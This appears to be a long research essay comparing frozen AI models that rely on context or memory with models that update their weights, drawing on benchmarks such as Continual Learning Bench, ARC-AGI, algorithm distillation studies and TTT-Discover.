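| Job | Problems | What experience can teach | What changes | What counts |
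|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring radio signals | 90 scans | Which channels are in use but silent at the moment | More channels become active after scans 30 and 60 | Overlap between the reported and true channels |
| Fixing software bugs | 19 bugs | Where the code and tests are | A different code library after the ninth bug | Fewer steps |
| Estimating patients' survival | 20 datasets | Which traits affect survival from an invented disease | Five studies measure different traits in different patients | Improvement over using each dataset's average |
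| Answering questions from a database | 40 questions | The names and formats the database uses | The database's structure changes after question 20 | Fewer queries |
| Playing poker | 120 hands | The opponent's fixed strategy | The opponent changes four times | Profit |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 yearly forecasts | Growth rates and the effect of prices | A different store's sales are visible each year | Smaller errors |

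In the database job, the system answers questions about Amazon reviews of three kinds of product. The column names are obscure abbreviations, and electronics prices are in cents while the others are in dollars. The system may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer after q queries scores 1 − q/15, and a wrong answer scores zero. A system that needs six queries at first and one later would improve from 0.60 to 0.93.

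The database migration after question 20 makes some of this knowledge out of date, so a system that relies on its memory of the first 20 questions will give wrong answers, even if that memory is perfect. One table of product attributes loses rows and gets a name ending in "legacy", and a new table replaces it. Some review dates move to new columns, and 30% of the old values disappear. Electronics get a new column with updated prices, but the old price column stays. The price change is the easiest to miss, because a query that used to be right still runs and returns a plausible number.

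Accounts differ about whether the system is warned of the migration. Asawa said in a talk that it is, while *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026), a study that uses the same job, describes the migration as unannounced. Without a warning, the system has to notice that something has changed as well as work out which of its beliefs are out of date.

### Plain context against memory systems

Asawa and colleagues tested 12 combinations of a model and a way of remembering. The simplest was plain context, which keeps the whole history in the model's input for as long as it fits. With a notepad, the model keeps rewriting a set of notes to use later. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant. ACE updates a playbook after each problem. Claude Code and Codex are programming agents that summarise their own history when it gets too long.

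| Memory | Model | Reward (%) | Gain (%) | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 ± 4.1 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Plain context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0 ± 7.1 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1 ± 6.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| Plain context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2 ± 4.4 | 19.5 ± 4.1 | $49.60 |
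| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0 ± 3.3 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | $14.30 |
| Plain context | Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0 ± 4.7 | 16.4 ± 3.8 | $7.60 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 6.6 | 14.6 | $27.20 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6 ± 2.7 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 ± 5.7 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.2 ± 3.4 | 9.4 ± 3.0 | $13.30 |
| Plain context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6 ± 4.1 | 6.2 ± 3.8 | $15.20 |

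Gain is normalised gain averaged over the six jobs, so the best system achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement. Reward is scaled so that GPT-5.4 with no memory scores zero. The margins are 95% intervals.

With Sonnet 4.6, plain context gained 7.2 points more than the notepad, exceeding the combined uncertainty of about five points. With GPT-5.4, plain context clearly beat the notepad and ACE, but Mem0 gained just as much for the same price. The results therefore count against these particular notes and playbooks, but less clearly against memory systems in general.

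In the raw totals, learning was uneven across tasks. Sonnet 4.6 with plain context made 71% of the possible gain in forecasting sales, 23% to 25% on each of the database, radio signal and bug tasks, 7% in estimating survival and 3% at poker. Sales forecasting therefore supplied nearly half of its average. With the notepad, it did slightly better on sales, at 75%, but much worse at poker, where it won only about 1 big blind (a standard unit of betting) per hand, compared with 2.6 when it remembered nothing. Poker accounts for over 60% of the notepad's deficit.

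Those poker results are poor evidence that notes lose tacit knowledge, because beating these opponents takes little of it. The opponents follow fixed rules. One calls every bet and never bluffs, so a good player could learn how to beat it from a single sentence. The model either wrote bad notes or used them badly.

The gains are also less certain than the margins suggest. Asawa and colleagues ran nearly every system five times with memory but only once without it, and the margins leave out the uncertainty in that single run. In bug fixing, for example, Mem0 gained 2.3 points more than plain context with the same model, on a scale of 19. More than half of this difference arose because Mem0 scored lower in its run without memory.

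A system's total for the database job combines the questions before and after the migration, so it doesn't show how well the system revised its beliefs. Asawa and colleagues tried to address this by splitting each system's gain into the part from the first problem after a change, when the system has only old experience to use, and the part from later problems. By this measure, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad carried over the most from old experience, while plain context and Claude Code got most of their gain from adapting after a change. But only question 21 in the database job comes directly after a change, so this is a very small test of stale beliefs.

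In late November 2026, the leaderboard that Asawa and colleagues maintain still listed the same 12 systems, with no results for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. Some of its scores differ from the paper's. On the leaderboard, the highest gain with Sonnet 4.6 is 24.1%, a tie between Claude Code and plain context.

### Two failures to learn

In the sales job, one agent got a score of 0.945 and concluded that it had predicted too many sales in New York, including sales of king-size bed frames. It then forecast sales of about 230 frames for each of the next five years. Its score fell to 0.936, so it decided that it had predicted too few. Its new forecast rose by 16% a year, from 321 frames to 580.

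Asawa describes this as a failure to retain earlier experience, since a forecaster who had been too high and then too low would try something in between. That is fair, but the feedback was also poor. The agent got one score for 75 forecasts, and as AI Engineer's account of his talk notes, that score doesn't necessarily show whether a forecast was too high or too low. The agent was guessing which forecasts were wrong, and it drastically changed one because the score dropped by 0.009.

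The other failure was in estimating survival. Each study measures only some of the traits that matter, so a system has to combine what it learned from several studies. By the 15th dataset, one agent had seen data on family history, education and the level of a certain protein, and its notes contained relevant results. That dataset lacked the traits that defined 28 of the 36 groups of patients. The agent decided that those groups belonged to "a different study schema" and gave all 28 the dataset's average survival. It scored 0.005, while perfect estimates would score 0.162 on an average dataset.

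The system gets no score between datasets in this job, so the job tests whether a system can combine evidence more than whether it improves with practice. A human analyst doing the same job wouldn't find out that her estimates were wrong either.

In both cases the agent already had useful information and drew the wrong conclusion from it. Weight updates might have taught it better judgement, but so might better training before release. Asawa suggested another reason why elaborate memory systems did badly. A model that has processed its experience into notes may be more confident in them, and so slower to revise them when new information contradicts them.

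However, he expects methods that update weights to do better in the long run, after a year or two of easy improvements to frozen systems. The benchmark left them out partly because he thought few existing methods were good enough for realistic tasks, and partly because his group had limited computing power. He would prefer to train a new model from scratch to be good at learning, rather than add weight updates to a model that wasn't designed for them.

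### Updating weights on the job

In November 2026, *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* reported a comparison of this kind on other tasks. The researchers, at Apple and UC San Diego, gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, 109 tasks in four jobs: repairing one code library, handling files through the programming interfaces of several apps, measuring temperatures in a simulated laboratory, and correcting queries to a financial database. The agent made 16 scored attempts at each new task before learning from them and from further practice on the same task. It never saw anyone else's solutions.

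The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded, averaged over five orders of the tasks. "Weights" means training an adapter with GRPO. "Context" means keeping one successful attempt per task until the space for them is full.

| Job | No learning | Weights | Context | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code library | 13.4 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 37.6 |
| Files and apps | 57.7 | 61.3 | 78.2 | 74.5 |
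| Simulated laboratory | 15.6 | 31.8 | 53.2 | 58.1 |
| Database queries | 28.5 | 33.1 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Average | 28.8 | 37.0 | 49.4 | 51.6 |

A frozen model with a record of its successes improved by 20.6 points, two and a half times as much as a model whose weights were updated. SDPO, which trains the model to imitate what it would do if it could see a successful attempt or the feedback, slightly lowered the average when used alone. Adding GRPO to the best frozen agent gave another 2.2 points, about 1.3 standard errors if the runs are independent, and the combination scored higher in only 13 or 14 of 20 paired runs. When the context also kept failed attempts, GRPO added 6.3 points and scored higher in all 20 pairs, perhaps because it taught the model not to copy bad examples.

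The database job weakly suggests that weight updates catch up on longer jobs, once the frozen agent runs out of space. It has 44 tasks, about twice as many as each of the others, and is the only job where weight updates did as well as context. But it is also a different kind of work, and the two scores barely differ.

In the job with files and apps, GRPO restored checks that frozen agents tended to skip. For example, one late task was to split a $119 electricity bill between four people. In one attempt, an agent that relied on context asked each of the three roommates for $31.25 and finished without checking. An agent that also had weight updates calculated 119/4 = $29.75 and read its requests back before finishing. The second agent succeeded in all 16 attempts, compared with ten for the first.

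The model seems to have learned the useful professional habit of checking its work through practice. But the experiment had no arm in which the prompt told the model to check before finishing, so practice may have only elicited something the model could already do.

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* mentions an experiment by Fallah and colleagues in which weight updates beat in-context learning at following instructions in an adversarial setting. Storing lessons in weights may therefore work better for some kinds of practice, even if a record of past successes works better for navigating a familiar set of files.

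### Do skills belong in weights and facts in text?

Many people find it natural to divide learning this way, because skills are often harder to write down than facts. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) trained models by updating both their weights, which the paper calls slow, and their prompts, which it calls fast. They then measured how much each contributed. Every six training steps, GEPA revises a set of prompts, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the weights while the model uses those prompts.

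After training, Tiwari and colleagues tested each combination of old and new weights and prompts. In mathematics, almost all the gain came from the weights, which raised the score from 20.0% to 47.2%. On HoVer-hard, a test of checking claims against several documents, the new weights alone scored 11.6%, the new prompts alone 10.6%, and both together 21.2%. Weights and prompts also both contributed to the gain in predicting a program's output.

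The mathematics result is weaker support for putting skills in weights than it looks, because that experiment started from a different model. Qwen3-8B was already close to the maximum on the mathematics tests, so Tiwari and colleagues started from an earlier version that they had trained on mathematics solutions. This version was worse at following instructions, so improving its instructions couldn't help much. A good part of two other skills, checking claims and predicting a program's output, could be put in prompts. None of the three experiments tested whether a model stores new facts better in text or in weights.

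Learning in the weights and learning in the prompts also can't be fully separated once a model has used them together. When Tiwari and colleagues combined the new weights with a prompt that GEPA had written for the original model, the score on HoVer-hard fell from 21.2% to 17.9%. Some of what the model had learned evidently depended on using the new weights with their own prompts.

*ReasonCACHE* (February 2026) describes a third place to store a skill. It trains vectors that the model stores as part of its context, much as Cartridges does for documents, and leaves the weights frozen. People can't read these vectors as instructions, so a skill stored in them could remain tacit without being in the weights. If the method works for a skill, learning that skill may require gradient descent but doesn't require changing the weights.

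*Learning, Fast and Slow* also tests learning when the task changes, as it can in a job. Tiwari and colleagues trained one model continuously and switched the task every 200 steps, from checking claims to predicting a program's output to answering physics questions. With reinforcement learning alone, the model's score on the second task rose only from 18.5% to 21.1%. When they trained the prompts and weights together, it reached 39.8%.

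In another test, a model that had trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning alone barely learned to check claims, and its score stayed near zero for the rest of the 400 steps. A model that had trained with both reinforcement learning and prompts learned nearly as readily as one with no earlier training. The prompts appear to help by storing task-specific information, so the weights don't have to change as much.

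Text also helped when the model had no successes to learn from. In a puzzle about finding a path through a network, reinforcement learning alone made almost no progress for roughly 250 steps, because when every attempt fails, there is no better attempt to reinforce. The combined method began to succeed after about 50 steps. GEPA wrote advice based on where each path had gone wrong, and this advice produced the first few successes, which reinforcement learning could then use to update the weights.

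### The saxophone test

A researcher could turn Patel's comparison with saxophone students into an experiment. A simulated instrument would convert breath pressure, lip tension and finger positions into sound using rules chosen at random, so that no model's training data could describe them. In each session, the model would submit its settings one bar at a time and receive the resulting pitch and loudness. After every session, the researcher would score it on tunes it had not practised.

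In one arm, a fresh copy of the model would play each session after reading only the notes its predecessor wrote. In the other, one copy would change its weights after every session and begin the next with an empty context. If Patel is right, the chain of note-writers will stop improving while the updating copy continues to improve. To help explain the gap, a third arm would give a fresh copy the complete record of past sessions. If that copy kept up with the updating one, the notes were losing information that a frozen model could have used. A fourth arm would let the note-writers save programs. If they then caught up, Zvi would be right that code can hold the skill.

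The researcher could also measure tacit knowledge directly. After 100 sessions, the updating copy would write the best instructions it could for a fresh copy. If the fresh copy then played nearly as well, the updating copy could put most of its skill into words. If the fresh copy played badly, the updating copy might just be poor at explaining, so the researcher should also try instructions written by an outside model that had watched the updating copy play.

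Nobody seems to have run the whole test. Continual Learning Bench covers part of the chain of notes, and its results varied widely by job. Notes helped most in sales forecasting and hurt performance at poker. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared written playbooks with weight updates, but it used examples that the researchers had prepared for each stage. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* let agents learn from their own attempts, but its frozen agents kept full records instead of notes.

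*Learning, Fast and Slow* has the closest existing comparison between improving a model's instructions and changing its weights. Its instructions come from GEPA, which resembles Patel's saxophone teacher in that a separate model reads what went wrong and writes better instructions for the next attempt. These instructions raised the original model's score from 22.8% to 30.2% at predicting a program's output, and from 2.6% to 10.1% at checking claims. Reinforcement learning, which changes the weights, reached 41.4% and 19.7% without these instructions, more than twice the improvement in both skills.

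This is the best evidence so far for Patel's view of practice, though the two learners probably didn't get equal amounts of practice. Reinforcement learning had made about 280,000 attempts at predicting program output by that point, while a round of GEPA in the combined method used only about 700. GEPA also produces a short set of instructions, so the comparison doesn't include a frozen model with a long record of its own successes, which did better than weight updates in the experiment at Apple.

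### Do people keep improving for longer?

The best-known comparison of people and AI over time is RE-Bench, which the AI evaluation organisation METR published in 2024. Human experts and AI agents worked on the same seven machine-learning engineering problems, and the people gained more from extra time. With two hours for each problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the people. With eight hours, the people scored slightly higher, and with a total of 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agents.

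Those agents used models from 2024, so the point at which people overtake AI has probably moved and may no longer exist on these problems. RE-Bench also measures progress only within a single problem. An expert who does better in her eighth hour than in her second has learned something about that problem, but the scores don't show whether she would be any better when she started the next one. Most of an employee's improvement over six months is the kind that carries over to new problems.

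*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) gives an agent a series of machine-learning research problems, each with a fixed budget. It measures how earlier problems affect the agent's work on a new problem, including its first attempt, the ideas it tries and its final result. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) has longer sequences, with 100 tasks in each of five fields. The agent can revise a library of skills after each task, and the benchmark compares its score with that of an agent that does each task separately.

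In Continual Learning Bench, whether learning levelled off depended on the job. Sonnet 4.6 with plain context improved quickly at sales forecasting. Its lead over the version without memory had formed by the third forecast and then stayed fairly steady, but its average score was 0.83 out of 1, so it had little left to learn. It improved steadily at monitoring radio signals as it built up a map of the channels. It hardly improved at estimating survival, even though it had plenty of room to. Asawa wonders whether plain context would get worse over hundreds or thousands of tasks, since people manage jobs of that length without losing what they learned at the start.

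The benchmark has no human learning curves yet, though Snorkel AI says it is working on human baselines for some of the jobs. Measuring a person's gain from practice is harder than measuring a model's, because researchers can't erase a person's memory between questions. For the database job, they would need some people to answer all 40 questions in order, and a different newcomer for each question to measure performance without experience. One newcomer per question would give a very noisy baseline, and even five per question would mean hiring 200 people who know SQL.

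## Finding solutions that nobody supplied

In most jobs, a new employee can improve for a long time by copying colleagues who already do the work well. In his claim about game players, Byrnes expects a frozen model to stop improving once there is nobody left to copy, while a learner with changing weights continues to improve. To test this, researchers need tasks for which the model has never seen a good solution, ranging from small puzzles to open problems in mathematics.

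### A new rule in every puzzle

ARC-AGI is a collection of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle gives two to seven pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same hidden rule, such as filling in each closed shape, turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid and get every square right. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old puzzles doesn't help much.

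Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) report in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* that GPT-4o scored 9.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 21.0% on the public evaluation puzzles, compared with 60.2% for the average person. Their own method trained a model on each puzzle before it answered.

Suppose a puzzle has four example pairs. The software hides one pair and uses the other three as the examples in a practice puzzle with a known answer. It can hide any of the four and show the rest in six different orders, which makes 24 practice puzzles. The eight rotations and reflections of a square turn those into 192, and swapping colours makes more. The researchers trained a separate LoRA adapter on up to 250 of these for each real puzzle. The model then answered several rotated and reflected versions of the real question. The software undid the rotations and reflections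 in the answers and chose two by vote, since the rules allow two attempts.

With this method, a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights, already trained on artificial puzzles of the same kind, went from 18.3% to 47.1% on the 400 public puzzles. A stronger starting model reached 53.0%, and combining that model with a system that writes programs raised the score to about 62%, slightly above the average person's score. On a set of puzzles that the organisers keep hidden, the combined system scored 47.5%.

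Voting may account for some of the increase. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) measures the effects of voting and training separately on ARC's private puzzles. Voting over transformed versions, which doesn't change the model's weights, multiplied the score by 2.6, and training on each puzzle gave a further threefold increase. The results also depended on the quality of the practice puzzles. When Akyürek and colleagues left out the transformed versions, their model solved 55% fewer puzzles.

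They tried the same approach on 27 varied tasks from a test called BIG-Bench Hard, and it raised average accuracy to 57.8%, from 50.5% with examples in context. It helped most with tasks such as closing brackets in the right order. But accuracy fell from 85.7% to 80.4% on evaluating true-or-false expressions, which requires working through several steps. In all these experiments the model had to answer without first writing out any reasoning.

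### How the puzzle gap closed

*ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a technical report by Chollet and other organisers of the ARC competition, predicted that test-time training would be the main way for language-model systems to improve on tasks outside their original training. Reasoning models soon cast doubt on this. Akyürek and colleagues listed a score of 82.8% on the public puzzles for OpenAI's o3, which writes a long chain of thought before answering. By September 2026, OpenAI listed a score of 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles.

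ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games that have no instructions, so a system has to act to find out what the goal is. When ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the model scored 62.7% with the organisation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. Released models normally run with fixed weights, and the reported difference between the two set-ups was in how they handled context, though the scores alone don't show that the weights stayed fixed. If they did, better context management raised the score on unfamiliar games by 37 points and left almost no room for weight updates to improve it.

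In 2024, Llama 3 did much better on unfamiliar puzzles with test-time training than without it. This did not show that such puzzles require weight updates, because the frozen model had to answer without reasoning and the frozen models of two years later were not yet available to test. A gap like this is evidence about the frozen systems people have tried. It becomes stronger evidence for a general limit if it persists with better prompts, longer reasoning and newer models.

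The later scores don't prove that the original Llama 3 could have solved the puzzles without updates. The newer models started from different weights, and their developers had trained them on far more reasoning problems, perhaps including many puzzles of this type. So the newer models' weights may have contained, before the test began, some of what Llama 3 learned separately for each puzzle.

Byrnes could also say that these puzzles never required the kind of learning he cares about. In the discussion under his essay, he argued that a person who had read two billion lines of code could combine familiar ideas to do programming tasks that take a professional eight hours, and wouldn't need to learn anything new. *ARC Prize 2024* similarly describes test-time training as a "shallow recombination" of functions already in the pretrained model. If that is right, neither the updating system nor the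 frozen ones had to form a new concept, so the puzzles can't show whether forming one requires changing weights.

### Teaching a frozen model to learn by trial and error

Games allow a longer test because a player's score can keep rising well after the last example. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to make a frozen transformer improve at games through its own trial and error.

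They first ran an ordinary reinforcement-learning program, the teacher, on many versions of a game. In each version it began badly and continued until it had found the best way to play. They saved everything it did along the way, then trained a transformer, the student, to predict the teacher's next action. The student's loss was

L = −Σ log p(a_t | h_{t−1}, o_t),

where a_t is the teacher's action at step t, h_{t−1} is the history of observations, actions and rewards before it, and o_t is what the teacher can currently observe. Finally, they froze the student and let it play new versions of the game, with its own actions and rewards filling the context.

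The teacher improves over time, so a student that accurately predicts the teacher's next action should choose actions slightly better than those in its context. Those actions then enter the context, and the student should choose better ones again. If this works, the student has learned a way to improve.

One of the games, Dark Room, is played on a nine-by-nine grid. The player sees its own position but not the goal, and has 20 steps per attempt. The frozen student improved from one attempt to the next and needed less practice than the teacher had, although the teacher ended with a slightly higher score. The student needed a context covering two to four attempts to learn a nearly perfect method. Students trained only on expert play did not improve in most of the games.

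A critic pointed out online that Dark Room is too easy to support the paper's conclusion. The goal stays in the same square for the whole test, so once the student has found it, the student only needs a rule for returning to the last place that gave a reward, not a general method for learning.

Laskin and colleagues also used a game in which the player must find an invisible key and then an invisible door. There are 81 × 81 = 6,561 combinations of positions. The student trained on fewer than 2,000 of them but played almost perfectly on mostly new ones, so it can't have simply memorised each combination. But if the 2,000 were spread evenly, each key position and each door position would appear about 25 times in training. The student could have learned to return to the key's position and then to the door's.

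Their best evidence comes from a simpler problem, choosing between ten slot machines that pay out at different rates. The teacher was a standard method called UCB, which picks the machine with the highest value of

x̄_i + c√(ln t / n_i),

where x̄_i is the average payout of machine i so far, n_i is the number of times the player has tried it, t is the total number of tries and c sets how much to explore. In training, the good payouts were nearly always on odd-numbered machines. The researchers then moved them to even-numbered ones, and the frozen student still did almost as well as UCB. It could not have done this by remembering which machines usually paid, so it had probably learned something like UCB's rule. But UCB has no neural network and needs to store only ten averages and ten counts. Imitating it in context is a much smaller achievement than imitating a million changes to a network's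 weights.

### Stopping the teacher early

Byrnes thinks research of this kind confuses learning a skill from a teacher with learning how to learn. Suppose you watch a friend take an hour to beat the last opponent in a video game, mostly because she needs 20 tries to find its weak point. You then win in five minutes. You learned faster than she did, but only because she had already found the weak point. A frozen student that learns faster than its teacher may likewise be relying on what the teacher found, since it was trained on histories in which the teacher eventually played well.

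He proposes a test in which the researcher deletes the later part of every history, so that the student sees the teacher improving but never playing really well. The frozen student then plays for much longer than the histories it trained on. If it has learned how to learn, its score should keep rising past the best play it ever saw, as the teacher's did in the deleted part. If it has only learned what the teacher knew by the cut, its score should level off near the teacher's score at that point.

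Laskin and colleagues ran an experiment that looks similar. They filled the student's context with play from a half-trained teacher, and the student improved on it until its own play was nearly perfect. This doesn't settle the question, because their method trains each teacher until it converges on the best play, so the student had already seen excellent play in other versions of the same game. It could have recognised mediocre play and continued with the better play that usually follows it.

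The test also needs a control for random mistakes. Suppose the researcher stops the teacher when it makes the right move 70% of the time and random moves otherwise. A student that always chooses the teacher's most likely move will be right every time, so it will outperform the teacher without having learned anything about improvement. As a control, the researcher could train another student only on the teacher's last few attempts, which show the same level of play but no progress. The result would favour Byrnes's critics only if the student that saw the progress performed better than the one that did not.

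One commenter offered *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, a 2023 workshop paper by Louis Kirsch and colleagues, as a counterexample. Its students trained on one task with scrambled inputs and relabelled actions, which makes it harder to memorise a solution. One graph shows a frozen student performing far better than its teacher over 31 attempts. Byrnes suspected that the student had trained on later attempts, when the teacher was much better. The commenter checked and agreed, because the student's training data skipped through a history eight times as long. He withdrew his claim that the graph showed a student surpassing everything it had seen. He still thought another graph showed learning on different tasks, though with less confidence than before.

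The same commenter gave a better example, OmniRL, a system that trains on large numbers of randomly generated decision problems. He said the frozen model then learns small benchmark games unlike any in its training, improving gradually, as one would expect from a real learning method. That would answer the complaint that students only face slight variations on the teacher's tasks. But he reported that OmniRL does no better than a competent reinforcement-learning program trained on the game itself, and it handles only games with a limited set of situations and moves.

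*Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) replaces the transformer with Mamba, a design that carries a state forward from step to step, and argues that a model can predict the teacher correctly only if it approximates the teacher's way of improving. Byrnes's objection applies here too, because a model might instead recognise the task and the stage of learning, then recall how teachers usually played at the next stage. He noted that none of the four learning curves in the paper's opening figure showed a student doing better than its teacher.

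The closest thing to the proposed test is a small experiment that another participant in the discussion wrote with an AI's help. He trained a recurrent network to imitate the first 50 steps of UCB on slot machines, and reported that it kept learning successfully until step 100, twice as long as its examples. This gives some support to the view that frozen models can learn to learn, but it is one informal result with a very simple teacher, and 50 extra steps are far fewer than the millions in Byrnes's example.

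None of the published work in this dispute reports stopping the teachers early in a game they still had much to learn about. Anyone with saved histories could easily run this experiment by deleting the later part of each one and training the student again. If the student levelled off, that would support Byrnes's view of imitation. It would be weaker evidence about current language models, because developers also train those with reinforcement learning, which can reward a model directly for learning during a long task.

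### Training on one open problem

In an open problem, even the best human solution may be far from the best possible one. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, works on such problems using a language model whose weights never change. The model writes a program, a scoring program tests it, and the software puts some of the earlier programs and results into later prompts. The collection of programs gets better as this repeats.

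In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) also train the model. Their system, TTT-Discover, uses gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. In each of 50 rounds, the model makes 512 attempts at one problem, usually by improving on an earlier solution. The system then updates a LoRA adapter. When choosing where to start an attempt, the system favors solutions that have led to good results, but it sometimes returns to ones it has rarely used.

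Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average reward. For an open problem a single excellent solution is enough, so TTT-Discover instead maximises

J = log E[e^{βR}],

where R is the reward of an attempt, E is the average over attempts, and β sets how strongly the best ones dominate. Suppose four attempts earn rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 2. If the system weighted them by reward alone, the best would have 40% of the influence on the update. With β = 2, it has about 71%. In practice, the system adjusts β for each starting solution.

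One of the test problems comes from the mathematician Paul Erdős. Divide the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups, A and B, and subtract each number in B from each number in A. The aim is to make the most common difference occur as rarely as possible. For the numbers 1 to 4, putting 1 and 2 in A gives a difference of −2 twice, whereas putting 1 and 4 in A gives four differences that each occur once. For large n, mathematicians want to know how small the highest count can be as a fraction of n. Any good division proves an upper limit on this fraction, so a program can check the division and score it.

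Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared several systems on this problem and others. The two autocorrelation problems also require finding a function that proves a bound. In the denoising problem, programs remove measurement errors from data on which genes are active in single cells. OpenEvolve is an open version of AlphaEvolve. OpenEvolve and the separate attempts both used a frozen gpt-oss-120b, with 25,600 attempts each, the same number as TTT-Discover. AlphaEvolve used Google's Gemini 2.0 models.

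| Problem | Best human | AlphaEvolve | OpenEvolve | Separate attempts | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380965 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation problem (lower) | 1.50973 | 1.50317 | 1.50719 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation problem (higher) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9449 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| Denoising data from lung cells (higher) | 0.64 | – | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

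Systems with frozen model weights beat the best human result on all four problems. On Erdős's problem, even separate attempts did so, each starting with no experience of the others. If a model makes enough varied attempts and a program picks the best, the system can set a record without learning anything. Breaking a record is therefore weak evidence of learning. A more informative test is whether the system keeps improving after simple search stops finding better solutions.

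Weight updates still gave the best result on three of the four. AlphaEvolve did better on the second autocorrelation problem, and the two systems tied on packing circles into a square, where the small model Qwen3-8B, with weight updates, matched the best known arrangements. The comparison with AlphaEvolve is not matched for compute, since the systems used different models and Yuksekgonul and colleagues don't report AlphaEvolve's compute. OpenEvolve was also at a disadvantage because its prompts grew so long that many of its attempts ran out of context before the model had finished its answer.

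### What the updates added

A contest in writing fast programs for graphics chips allows a better comparison. The programs had to perform an operation used heavily by AlphaFold, a system for predicting protein structures. All the versions below started from the same model and had the same number of attempts, and the times are for an Nvidia H100 chip.

| Method | Fastest program (microseconds) |
|---|---|
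| Frozen weights, each attempt from scratch | 5,352 |
| Weight updates, each attempt from scratch | 5,274 |
| Frozen weights, building on earlier programs | 2,061 |
| Updates for average reward, building on earlier programs | 1,986 |
| Full TTT-Discover method | 1,203 |
| Best human program | 1,371 |

Keeping earlier programs cut the time by 61% without any weight updates. Weight updates alone had almost no effect, but when the model could also build on earlier programs, updating with the special objective cut the time by a further 42%, enough to beat the best human. Without updates, both the average and the best results stopped improving during the run. Both systems began with the same weights, so this is good evidence that changing weights can improve the results of search.

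This is still only one problem, with one reported result for each version. The frozen version received an earlier program to improve but no notes about which ideas had failed, so it might have kept improving with a better memory. The comparison also didn't include a version that updated its weights on an unrelated problem. Yuksekgonul and colleagues mention separate research in which training on a single mathematics problem improved a model's results on others. Some of the gain here could likewise be elicitation, if training mainly made the model a more careful programmer. A researcher could check by training a copy on a different chip program, freezing it, and letting it search for this one.

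Comparing the systems by number of attempts also slightly favours the one that updates. In a typical attempt, the model reads 3,000 tokens and writes 16,000, so a full run of 25,600 attempts comes to about 490 million tokens and costs around $500. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as reading or writing it, so TTT-Discover does roughly four times as much arithmetic as a frozen system making the same number of attempts. With that much arithmetic, the frozen system could make about 100,000 attempts. The difference in cost would be less than fourfold, because chips write tokens less efficiently than they train on them.

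In a second chip contest, the updating system's programs were no faster than the best human entry. On the denoising problem, its lead over OpenEvolve was only 0.01 or 0.02, depending on the cells. An outside biologist cautioned that a better denoising score might not lead to better biology.

The winning solutions used mostly familiar ideas. The contest's organisers said the fastest program followed a strategy similar to that of the best human ones but carried it out better, mainly by combining more steps to reduce traffic to the chip's memory. For the first autocorrelation problem, the model used linear programming, as earlier mathematicians had, and later concentrated on the constraints that mattered most. These solutions count as discoveries under the paper's definition, which requires only a higher score than any known solution, but they are weaker evidence about Byrnes's claim that a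 learner needs changing weights to acquire new concepts.

AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, also trains on the problem it is trying to solve. According to Yuksekgonul and colleagues, a language model generates easier problems related to the target, and AlphaProof does reinforcement learning on them. This can help when every attempt at the original problem fails, because the system can still solve some of the easier ones and learn from them. TTT-Discover in its present form can't work on pass-or-fail problems, because it needs a score that distinguishes slightly better solutions from slightly worse ones. AlphaProof's Olympiad results can't be compared directly with AlphaEvolve's, because the two systems worked on different problems. To find out what the training adds, a researcher would have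 to give a frozen AlphaProof the same problems and the same compute.

### A small sealed population

In all these experiments, people choose the problem and decide what counts as progress. The population in Byrnes's thought experiment would have to do both for a century. A small version could last a month and use an artificial world. A program would choose the world's laws at random, so that no model could have read about them. The world would contain simple particles that form larger structures, which behave in regular ways. Nobody could calculate the behaviour of a large structure from its particles in the time available, so the population would need to invent useful concepts, as chemists did with acids and metals.

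The researchers would start four populations with the same weights, experimental tools and total compute. Two would have frozen weights but could each keep a shared library of notes and programs. Only one of these two could write programs that train neural networks, because Byrnes wouldn't count such training as the members' own learning. The third population would update its weights on what its members observed and wrote. The fourth would retrain itself every few days and release a frozen version, trained on data its members chose.

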